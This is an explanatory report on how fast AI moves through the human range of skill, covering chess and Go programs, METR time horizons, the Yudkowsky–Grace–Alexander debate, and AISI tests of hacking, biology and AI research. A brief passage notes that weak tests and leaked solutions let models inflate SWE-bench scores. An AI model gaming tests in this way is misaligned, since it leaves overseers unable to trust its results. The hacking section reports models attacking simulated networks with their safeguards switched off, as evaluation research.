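DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) two months later. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero left out features specific to Go and allowed for draws. AlphaZero used almost the same settings in all three games but trained a separate network for each.

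Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported the final results.

| Game | Training time | When it overtook an earlier program | Result of the final match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Beat Stockfish with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws |
| Shogi | About 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | About 13 days | 30 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

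The training times are short because DeepMind used so many chips at once. In the 2017 run, 5,000 specialised chips played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second. A single chip would have needed five years to play that many, and a person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years.

In nine hours of training, AlphaZero caught up with six decades of work on chess programs, but it was only slightly ahead of the best of them. Its score against Stockfish corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points, or less than a year and a half of progress at the average rate in chess. The many draws may make the lead look smaller than it was.

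AlphaZero also started with some knowledge. Its developers gave it the rules, which it used to look ahead and to score games, and designed its inputs and outputs to fit the board's grid. They took most of the algorithm and its settings from AlphaGo Zero. The nine hours are therefore how long training takes once researchers have a method that works.

### Why perfect simulators were not enough

Chess, draughts and Go had perfect simulators from the beginning, since any program that can play a legal game contains one. Programs still took over 30 years to cross the human range in each game. "It took us decades of work on these games", Murray Campbell of IBM told Popular Science in *When it comes to board games, humans don't stand a chance*.

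Part of the reason is that unlimited practice is useful only on a fast computer. On hardware 10,000 times slower, AlphaZero's nine-hour training run would have taken about ten years. At the rate computing power grew in chess, an increase of that size takes about 29 years, so a comparable project in 1988 would have needed those ten years even with AlphaZero's methods.

Researchers also lacked those methods. NeuroChess, a chess program from 1995, learned to predict the results of games with a neural network, but won only 13% of its games against GnuChess, a conventional program. By 2009 a program called Meep, which started with random weights and learned through self-play, had won 13 of 15 games against international masters. However, Silver and colleagues note that people had designed the features it used to evaluate positions, and that it relied on the usual alpha-beta search. By then, conventional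 programs had passed the best humans.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, notes that Go programs had to learn how to judge a position. Self-play therefore mattered more in Go, and a perfect simulator was of limited use until researchers had networks that could learn from it. In StarCraft, AlphaStar needed human games as well as such networks to play well.

### Automatic scoring for language models

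Most of what language models do has no simulator, but a program can check many answers in mathematics and code. Developers have used these checks much more heavily since 2024 in reinforcement learning. In this training, the model tries a problem many times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against a set of tests. The model's weights are then adjusted to make it more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempts.

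As in self-play, the model can practise without a person marking each attempt. But self-play also supplies an opponent that improves with the program, whereas a language model needs a supply of problems of the right difficulty. If it fails every attempt at a problem, it has no success to learn from.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the effect of these methods on four measures of progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and tested how well each predicted the next six months. On three measures, the best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores jumped when they appeared in 2024 and have since improved two to three times as fast as those of other models.

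The three measures that sped up depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. This fits the idea that automatic scoring speeds up progress. However, at about the same time, developers began letting models use much more computing power on each question, so we can't tell how much of the change came from training.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data to compare with. Its tasks also involve programming, and a program can score them, but models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused on training models for such conditions. If so, automatic scoring speeds up progress only on the tasks developers choose to train for.

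Automatic scoring can also reward the wrong thing. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, and the best score rose by 67.3 percentage points in one year. Margondai and colleagues cite estimates that leaked solutions and weak tests have inflated SWE-bench success rates severalfold. In chess, the rules determine who won, so a program can't win by exploiting a badly written test.

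### METR's comparison of domains

If automatic scoring shortens crossings, progress should be faster in domains that have it. In July 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared progress across several domains. It measured time horizons, meaning how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used published scores from nine existing tests instead of running new experiments. It assumed that an AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

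$$P = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2(h/t)}}$$

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the AI's time horizon, *c* is the chance of guessing the answer, and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *c* is zero, an AI has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. With METR's typical *β* of 0.6, its chance of completing a task eight times as long is 14%.

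| Domain | Time horizon, compared with software and reasoning | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | Doubling every 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driver-assistance system | Not directly comparable | About 0.6 doublings a year |

Crossing times depend more on how fast the horizon grows than on how long it is at a given point. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, or about two years at one doubling every four months. Computer use therefore started later than software but progressed no more slowly, while driving did progress more slowly. Going from one-minute tasks to 40-hour tasks requires about 11 doublings, which would take just under four years at one every four months but almost 19 years at the rate in driving.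 This is only a rough substitute for crossing the range of human skill, because a longer task isn't always a harder one.

The human times are also rough. One of the researchers timed himself on mathematics problems and estimated the times for programming problems from his own experience. For one of the two computer-use tests, METR had only overall scores, so it had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. These weaknesses could change the size of the gap, but probably not enough to remove a 40- to 100-fold difference.

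The comparison is a poor test of automatic scoring, because nearly all the domains had it. METR notes that tests like these are almost always cheap to run and score, so the gap in computer use must have another cause. In a sample of 550 failures on one of the tests, more than three-quarters involved inaccurate mouse clicks. But models did about as badly on the other test, where they could read web pages as text, so clicking explains only part of the gap. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), which still uses METR's figure for computer use, lists working directly in text and being able to verify results as separate advantages.

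That leaves driving as the only real contrast, and its data are the weakest. METR used reports, mostly from volunteers, of how far Tesla's system drove before the human driver took over. The volunteers may have turned it on only where they expected it to work. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead, but Waymo did not publish the figures METR needed.

More recent results allow a better comparison between tasks with checkable answers and similar work without them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that models' time horizons on METR's mainly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

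The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that their performance drops substantially when people assess the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI in METR's November update, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring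 philosophical arguments.

These results show lower performance on hard-to-score tasks but don't establish slower progress, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on those tasks too. Some evidence suggests that they are improving more slowly on them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. But four months is a short time, and the difference depends on how accurate the extrapolation is as well as on how much harder real work is.

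### Sorting the domains

The table lists the crossings covered so far. "Exact" means that the simulator reproduces the task perfectly or that the scoring does not depend on anyone's opinion.

| Domain | Simulator | Automatic scoring | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Exact | Exact | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Exact | Exact | About 38 years |
| Two-player poker | Exact | Exact, but luck affects results | About 33 years |
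| Go | Exact | Exact | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Exact | Exact | About 20 years, to high professional level |
| Drone racing | Approximate | Exact | Under 6 years, from half a professional's speed |
| Labelling photographs | None | Against human labels | 3 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | None | Against doctors' grades | 20 years, from just below expert level |
| Graduate science questions | None | Against an answer key | About 1 year, upper part of the range only |
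| Forecasting | None | Exact, but only after the event | About 1 year, from clearly behind professionals to level with them |
| City driving | Approximate | Partial, because crashes are rare | Unfinished |
| Housework | Approximate | Exact in simulated homes | Barely begun |

The tasks with exact simulators have the longest completed crossings, the opposite of what we would expect if simulators shortened the crossing. One reason is that a simulator lets the crossing start earlier. It is easy to write a program that plays legal chess and looks a few moves ahead, and that was enough to reach beginner level in 1957. Nobody could write such a simple program for photographs, so programs reached beginner level there only when computers were much faster and methods much better. A simulator can therefore make the measured crossing longer even if it speeds up progress at every stage.

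Simulators seem to have helped most in the upper part of the human range. AlphaGo and AlphaStar rose through it quickly with the help of self-play, and the racing drone Swift beat champions after training mostly in a simulator. But all three used deep neural networks, and AlphaGo and AlphaStar also had a great deal of computing power. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the simulator from these other advantages, especially since programs that label photographs crossed the human range quickly without a simulator.

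Housework is another domain where a simulator and automatic scoring have not been enough. The BEHAVIOR Challenge offers simulated homes and scores attempts automatically, but its 2025 winner failed most of its attempts. The winning program learned from human demonstrations, so more practice in the simulator might have helped.

Automatic scoring seems to fit the record better, because every completed crossing in the table had some form of it. But researchers need a reliable score to establish when AI overtook people, so AI may have surpassed people at some hard-to-score tasks without anyone being able to date it. Scoring also did not guarantee a fast crossing. Programs took twenty years to reach expert level in diagnosing retinopathy, even though researchers could compare them with doctors throughout.

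Language models have also improved quickly on at least one test that needs human judges because no program can mark the work. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in nine months, a gain of about 350 points on the rough Elo-type scale. The gain on the graduate science questions was 420 points in about a year. The comparison is sensitive to small changes in the 2.5%, and some of the projects may involve skills that models learned from automatically scored tasks.

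## Is the human range narrow compared with the whole scale of intelligence?

Computing power, simulators and automatic scoring affect how fast AI improves, but the time it takes to cross the human range also depends on how wide that range is. Some writers on AI risk have argued that the human range of general intelligence is tiny compared with the whole scale. If so, chess and Go are exceptions, and an AI capable of any kind of mental work would go from the level of a dull person to that of a brilliant one almost at once.

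### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research organisation now called MIRI, argued in his May 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* that the human range is narrow compared with the whole scale of intelligence. People usually picture intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky drew a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The two humans were close together, and the line continued far to their right.

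Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking the human range is narrow was anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a hippocampus, and may differ only by minor genetic adjustments. He thought a chimpanzee could not tell them apart.

In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) explained why evolution should make people so alike. Suppose a complex ability needs ten genes, and half the population has each one. If the genes are independent, only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, has all ten. Each gene is useless without the other nine, so it gives its carriers almost no advantage and natural selection will not spread it. If 99% of people have each gene, about 90% have the full set, and selection can favour improvements to it. Complex machinery must therefore be nearly universal within a species, and individuals can differ only in the details.

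The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented a similar picture in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He compared the physicist Edward Witten with Kanzi, an ape that had learned 200 symbols. Only 250,000 generations separate them from their last common ancestor, which Bostrom considered too few for complicated new mechanisms to evolve. He concluded that fairly minor changes must account for the difference. He expected AI to need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee's and more again to reach the village idiot's, but then to pass Witten "a few moments later".

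Similar brains are weak evidence for this prediction. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky's essay appeared, pointed out that a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex and a hippocampus, so by this test the distance from mouse to Einstein is tiny too. In his talk, Bostrom argued that minor changes separate an ape from Witten, yet he expected AI to need years of hard work to get from chimpanzee level to human level. If engineering that small biological difference can take years, crossing the human range could also take years.

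The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, made a related objection to Bostrom. Brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, but the earlier growth gave no animal anything like human power, so the size of a change in the brain is a poor guide to its effect.

### Room above humans and effort between them

Yudkowsky's line combines two easily confused claims. The first is that minds could be far more intelligent than any human. The second is that turning an AI as capable as a dull person into one as capable as a genius takes little extra effort.

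The brain's physical limits give strong reason to think that intelligence can exceed the human level. Bostrom noted that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times. Signals in the brain travel at up to 100 metres a second, about three million times slower than light. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. But we can't infer from these limits how much effort it takes to get from one human level to another.

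Chess shows that AI can take a long time to cross the human range even when there is plenty of room above the best human. The best programs are now far ahead of Magnus Carlsen, but programs took about 49 years to cross that range.

In 2008 Anna Salamon, replying to Yudkowsky's essay, distinguished the effort of designing a mind from what that mind can accomplish. The difference between chimpanzees and humans took much longer to evolve than the differences among humans, so it probably required more design effort. It is less clear that the difference in accomplishments is also larger, since neither a chimpanzee nor the village idiot could have discovered general relativity. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would differ much. He warned that a biased measure, such as the number of times someone has invented general relativity, can make Einstein's lead look as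 large as one likes.

Only design effort determines how long AI takes to cross the human range. Matthew Barnett notes in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* that this time determines how much warning people would have before powerful AI arrives.

### How much time AI spent in the human range

AI Impacts replied to Yudkowsky and Bostrom with evidence from past AI progress. If the human range were a small part of the scale, AI should spend most of its time below human level and very little within the human range. The table shows how this prediction fares on the tasks with the best historical records.

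| Task | Years from first attempt to beginner | Years in the human range | Share of the total spent in the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 | About 49 | Nearly all |
| Draughts | 4–5 | About 38 | Nearly 90% |
| Go | Under 19 | Over 30 | Over 60% |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | Over 14 | 3 | Under 18% |

Only ImageNet resembles Yudkowsky's picture, and the time AI took to cross the human range there rises to at least eight years if the top of the range is a person who has practised for two months. The test is imperfect because it depends on when researchers first attempted each task, but no plausible change to the dates would make the human range in chess or draughts look narrow.

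AI Impacts also made a rougher estimate for the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, where programs took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best players, as IBM's Watson did in 2011. AI Impacts guessed that the full human range was at least four times as wide as that gap, so crossing it would take about a decade or more. This is weak evidence because nobody measured how far beginners are below champions.

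Human performance also varies widely. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and one person scored 100. However, producing ten times as much need not require a brain ten times as hard to design. AI Impacts acknowledged that learning and other skills could explain part of the variation, and that AI might cross the human range faster in general intelligence, where training may matter less.

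Barnett later suggested that people with the same background and motivation differ less in how fast they learn new tasks than in how well they perform tasks they have learned. This would explain how people with similar brains can differ so much in skill. But an AI has to perform as well as an expert to replace one, so it would still have to cross the wider range in performance.

### The mutation argument

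*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) offers another reason why similar brains can perform very differently. The smartest people may have better copies of the same design rather than a better design.

Grace compared people to a yard of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. If a broken fuel tank slows one down, a mechanic might fix it in an afternoon, because almost all the design work is already done. An inventor whose first car is equally slow might need two centuries to make it as fast as a working rocket car. An AI that performs like an impaired person is like the inventor's car, because its developers have no finished design to restore.

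Random genetic damage could produce this kind of variation among people. Each generation adds new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes some old ones because their carriers have fewer surviving children. In a simple model, each person has *U* new harmful mutations, and each mutation reduces the number of surviving children by a share *s*. If people carry *n* on average, selection removes about *sn* per person in each generation. The average stays constant when

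$$U = sn, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{U}{s}$$

For example, if each person has one new harmful mutation, and each such mutation reduces the number of surviving children a person has by 1%, people will carry 100 of them on average. By chance, about one person in fifty would carry fewer than 80, and one in fifty more than 120. If many of these mutations slightly impair the brain, people will differ in intelligence.

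This calculation doesn't depend on how hard it is to design a better brain. We would expect variation among people whether the design work was easy or extremely difficult, so the variation is little evidence either way. Grace allowed that it would be informative in one case, if the harm done by a typical mutation reflected how hard it is to make a small improvement.

The mutation argument is compatible with Yudkowsky's point about the ten genes, because people can all inherit the same complex machinery and still have different small faults in it.

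Grace's most extreme example was a dead brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI surpassed the abilities of a dead person long ago, but nobody concluded from this that it would soon surpass living people. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, but replied that bright and dull brains must also differ in important ways that their overall structure does not reveal.

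The same reader suggested that computers, too, might quickly become better copies of one design. Grace thought it would be strange if a field that had received so much effort had a good design but only broken copies of it. Developers have made language models much more capable by training similar designs with more computing power, which partly supports the reader. But Epoch AI's comparison of models trained with the same recipe implies that getting from the average human to the top performer takes about ten orders of magnitude more effective compute, which is much more than a quick fix.

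The general damage caused by mutations may explain differences in general ability better than it explains particular talents. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) points out that poorer connections between neurons, for example, should impair nearly every ability. Yet someone can be brilliant in many fields and bad at mathematics.

If the mutation argument is right, it only removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly. The evidence for slow crossings still has to come from the timelines.

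### Alexander's alternatives

Scott Alexander, who wrote *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, accepted Yudkowsky's argument until he saw Grace's data. He doubted that mutations were a full explanation, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immensely larger than the one between an average person and Einstein.

Human brains may not be built for chess. Alexander imagined a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building things out of blocks. She could build a calculator out of the blocks, but it would be very slow even on a fast computer. Most people may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, while the best players manage to use more of the brain's power.

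This would explain why the first complete chess program was already about as good as a beginner. It also fits untrained people's high scores on ImageNet, because brains evolved to recognise objects. But Alexander noted that driving also relies on natural abilities, and in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst and the best human drivers. They have improved since, but still cannot drive everywhere people can. Graduate science questions are as unnatural as chess, yet language models went from well below experts to above them in about a year. So the explanation accounts better for where the human range starts than for how fast AI crosses it.

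Alexander also considered whether AI might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that it falls within the human range only on average. A self-driving car may have excellent reflexes but cope badly with ice. Long after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people could still exploit weaknesses in chess computers.

He found it surprising that such extreme strengths and weaknesses would so often average out to a human level. One of his readers suggested what may be part of the answer, that people hold contests only when both sides have a chance. Language models fit this mix of abilities well, since they can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove but still don't meet Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. The mix explains chess less well, because even if weaknesses held chess programs back, we would still need to know why those weaknesses took half a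 century to disappear.

Alexander's remaining suggestion was that the human range is wide. He imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that reached 20 after five years and kept improving at the same rate would reach the village idiot's level after 12.5 years and Einstein's after 50. It would spend three-quarters of those 50 years in the human range, a share between those for Go and draughts.

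The biological evidence for this scale is ambiguous. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That spread of 450 is not much smaller than the gap of 550 between the smallest of these brains and a large chimpanzee's. But brain size is a poor measure of intelligence. A measure that adjusts brain size for body size gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Chimpanzees score five times as high as mice, while humans score only three times as high as chimpanzees, yet the human lead over chimpanzees is 5 points and the chimpanzee lead over mice is 2. Without an agreed unit, nobody can say how wide the human range is on a scale that includes other animals.

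A wide human range fits the evidence from board games best, but it would also mean that evolution raised intelligence a long way in a short time. That is worrying because intelligence may then be easy to increase once the basic design exists. Alexander compared this to a hydrogen bomb, which is hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. He noted that AI progress had not yet looked like this. Language models have since come closer, because adding computing power reliably improves them. But improving them this way is not easy, because each further gain of the same size takes many times more computing power.

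### Yudkowsky's concession in 2025

In 2025 a user of the social network X wrote that recent years had shown the chart with the tiny gap to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but that it was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey. He said AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. He also said he had won a bet on the subject, apparently about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

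Seven per cent of 75 years is just over five years, which is close to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's estimate of just under five for technical questions, though the last part of that estimate is a forecast. The crossing in chess took about 65% of a 75-year period. But measuring the crossing for language models as a share of AI's whole history makes it look shorter, because that history includes decades in which such models did not exist.

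Some readers thought Yudkowsky had nothing to concede, because they took the chart to be about how far intelligence could extend above the human level. He answered that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. Others objected that even a few years was much slower than he had once expected. His book chapter, as quoted in a discussion of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, had called sharp jumps in intelligence the "dominant probability".

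Another commenter suggested a test. If GPT-2, from 2019, was about as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and GPT-4, from 2023, was above the village idiot, the step from chimpanzee to village idiot took at most four years. Yudkowsky's chart implies that the step from there to Einstein should have been much shorter. More than three and a half years after GPT-4, AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, but it still fell short of ordinary professional standards in other work. Even in mathematics, the second step took nearly as long as the first. The test is rough, because GPT-2 could write sentences, which no chimpanzee can, but had none of a chimpanzee's physical skills.

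People also disagree about whether AI has entered the human range at all. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that the evidence for human-level intelligence is clear. Some participants in the 2025 debate thought that good test scores did not show that models had the kind of general intelligence even a village idiot has. One doubted that AI could yet work as independently as the worst professionals in many occupations. If AI has not entered the human range, its recent progress can neither support nor refute Yudkowsky's chart.

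Another defence of the chart is that models make up for limited intelligence with vast knowledge. If so, they might cross the human range slowly even though only a small difference in brain design separates dull people from brilliant ones. As evidence, one participant noted that a person improves much more from a thousand games of chess or Go than a program does.

But researchers have had little reason to make programs learn from so few games, because programs can easily generate more by playing themselves. Another participant estimated that game-playing networks are about 100 times smaller than language models, which are 10 to 100 times smaller than the brain. Larger networks generally learn more from the same amount of data, so the comparison does not show that AI needs a fundamentally different kind of intelligence to learn as fast as people.

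### Learning from human text

Some defenders of Yudkowsky's view attribute the slow crossing to the way language models learn. Ordinary writing is abundant, so a model that learns to predict it soon reaches something like ordinary human performance. To improve further in the same way, the model would need just as much brilliant writing, which is much harder to collect. Progress would then slow because good data are scarce, even if the gap between a dull mind and a brilliant one is small. An AI that did not depend on human examples might still cross the range very fast.

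The main objection is that measured progress shows no such slowdown. Models' time horizons grew at least as fast after GPT-4 as before, and more recent results from METR and Epoch AI show no general slowdown either.

The defenders replied that they meant something different. One training run can take a model from knowing nothing to roughly human performance within months, but going further takes years of research and many new models. Progress from one model to the next can therefore be steady even though each model's early training is extremely fast. This is true, but it doesn't show that progress slows at human level. Every new chess program also started from nothing, and the time to cross the human range depends on how fast the best program improves from year to year.

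A more modest version of the explanation fits the evidence better. Imitating people may work less and less well near the top of the human range, while other kinds of training can keep improving a system from there. Further training took AlphaStar well past the level it had reached by imitating human games, and AlphaGo Zero overtook an identical network trained on human games. Practice on problems with checkable answers may also take language models past the level they reach by imitation. If so, dependence on human examples should slow AI most in work that is hard to score.

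It cannot explain the longest crossings, however, because chess and draughts programs did not learn from human text.

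## How quickly is AI crossing the human range in hacking, biology and AI research?

An AI that is very good at hacking, biology or AI research could break into important systems, help someone make a weapon or speed up the development of stronger AI. Language models have improved quickly in all three fields. The tests show fairly well when the models reached expert level, but none compares them with the best people in the world, so we can't say whether or when they became superhuman.

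| Field | Early result | Expert level |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, written questions | About 40% below the score of people with PhDs, 2022 | Passed the PhD holders in early 2024 |
| Hacking exercises | Under 9% success at apprentice level, late 2023 | First success at expert level in 2025, about 70% by spring 2026 |
| AI research, designing experiments | About 3% as efficient as a good expert, June 2023 | Passed good experts in 2026 |

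### Hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. Many of its hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises, where the player has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve hidden text. AISI grades the exercises by the experience a person would need, from under a year for an apprentice to more than ten years for an expert.

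In late 2023 models succeeded at under 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Two years later the best models averaged 50%. Progress at expert level was faster. No model could complete any expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In a later AISI comparison reported by The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

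Models therefore went from failing most apprentice tasks to solving most expert ones in about two and a half years. Some of the gain may come from longer attempts, because AISI limited many of its tests to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) but allowed up to 50 million in the 2026 expert-level tests. The levels also describe the tasks, not the scores of people who tried them, so a hacker with ten years' experience might solve more or less than 70% of the expert tasks.

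A real attack involves many steps across several computers. To test whether models can carry one out, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to finish.

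These networks were easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending them and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, less than eight months after Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, never solved it. AISI had the models' safeguards against hacking switched off, so a member of the public might not be able to get the same results.

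AISI also measures time horizons for hacking, using a stricter standard of 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

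By that point the test was too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, and it had few human times for the longest tasks. We can be confident that hacking skill was growing quickly, but we don't know how long a task the newest models could complete.

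Success on test networks had not led to a surge in attacks by September 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers had issued security fixes at record rates since June, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Models from four companies did reach real systems during security tests that summer. Most got in with basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details, that take far less skill than an expert-level exercise.

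### Biology

AISI compared models with people with PhDs or similar professional experience in biology or chemistry. The test had more than 280 open-ended questions in each field, covering experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

In 2022 the best models scored roughly 23% in biology, about 40% less than the experts. They overtook the experts at the beginning of 2024, and by late 2025 they scored roughly 61%, about 60% more than the experts. That is a gain of about 290 points in three years on the rough Elo-type scale. Models improved more than twice as fast as the average rate in chess, but much more slowly than on GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, where they gained 420 points in about a year.

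Troubleshooting questions, which are about why an experiment has gone wrong, are closer to laboratory work. In biology, the experts scored 44% on these. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored about 83%, almost 90% higher than the experts' score. Models took longer to pass the experts on questions that include photographs. Until shortly before mid-2025, they gave much worse answers than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could, and then they passed the experts.

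AISI uses language models to grade the troubleshooting answers, and is still working on ways to check the grading. If the graders share the tested models' mistakes, the scores will be too high. AISI has stronger evidence that models can write feasible protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. Models first did so in late 2024, and laboratory tests of a selection confirmed that the protocols could work.

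The experts' scores help show when models reached expert level, but not when they overtook beginners, because AISI did not give beginners the same questions. A high score also does not mean that a model could complete a project by itself. In late 2025, models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but still struggled to complete the design.

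Biological risk also depends on how much a model helps someone without training. AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for a virology task, some with leading models and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% had succeeded with the internet alone, for example, the odds would have been 0.25, and multiplying them by 4.7 gives 1.18, or a 54% chance of success. The interval also gives a rough idea of the study's size, because one this narrow requires at least about 230 protocols in a simple comparison of two groups.

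The study measured writing, but someone with a good protocol can still fail in the laboratory. AISI reports that novices with access to a language model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But the heaviest users may also have been the most determined. To find out how much the model helped, researchers have to compare novices who had access to one with similar novices who didn't.

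### Time horizons in AI research

Much of AI research consists of writing software and running experiments on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete. The best public models then had a horizon of about an hour, and by November 2026 the longest was 27 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

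These people have about five years' relevant experience on average. METR gives them the same instructions as the models and averages the times of those who succeed. They are new to each project, so a task that takes them 27 hours might take much less time for an employee who already knows the software. But leaving out failed attempts makes the tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for these failures would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

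The rise from one hour to 27 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This is slower than the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimate, probably because the 27 hours come from a newer, harder set of tasks. METR's previous set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Estimates near that limit were very uncertain. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. The next leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. In March, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the prediction was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours was close to Cotra's prediction, although the harder tasks make the two difficult to compare.

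Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have made earlier progress look faster than it was, but it can't explain the rise since March 2025, when the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

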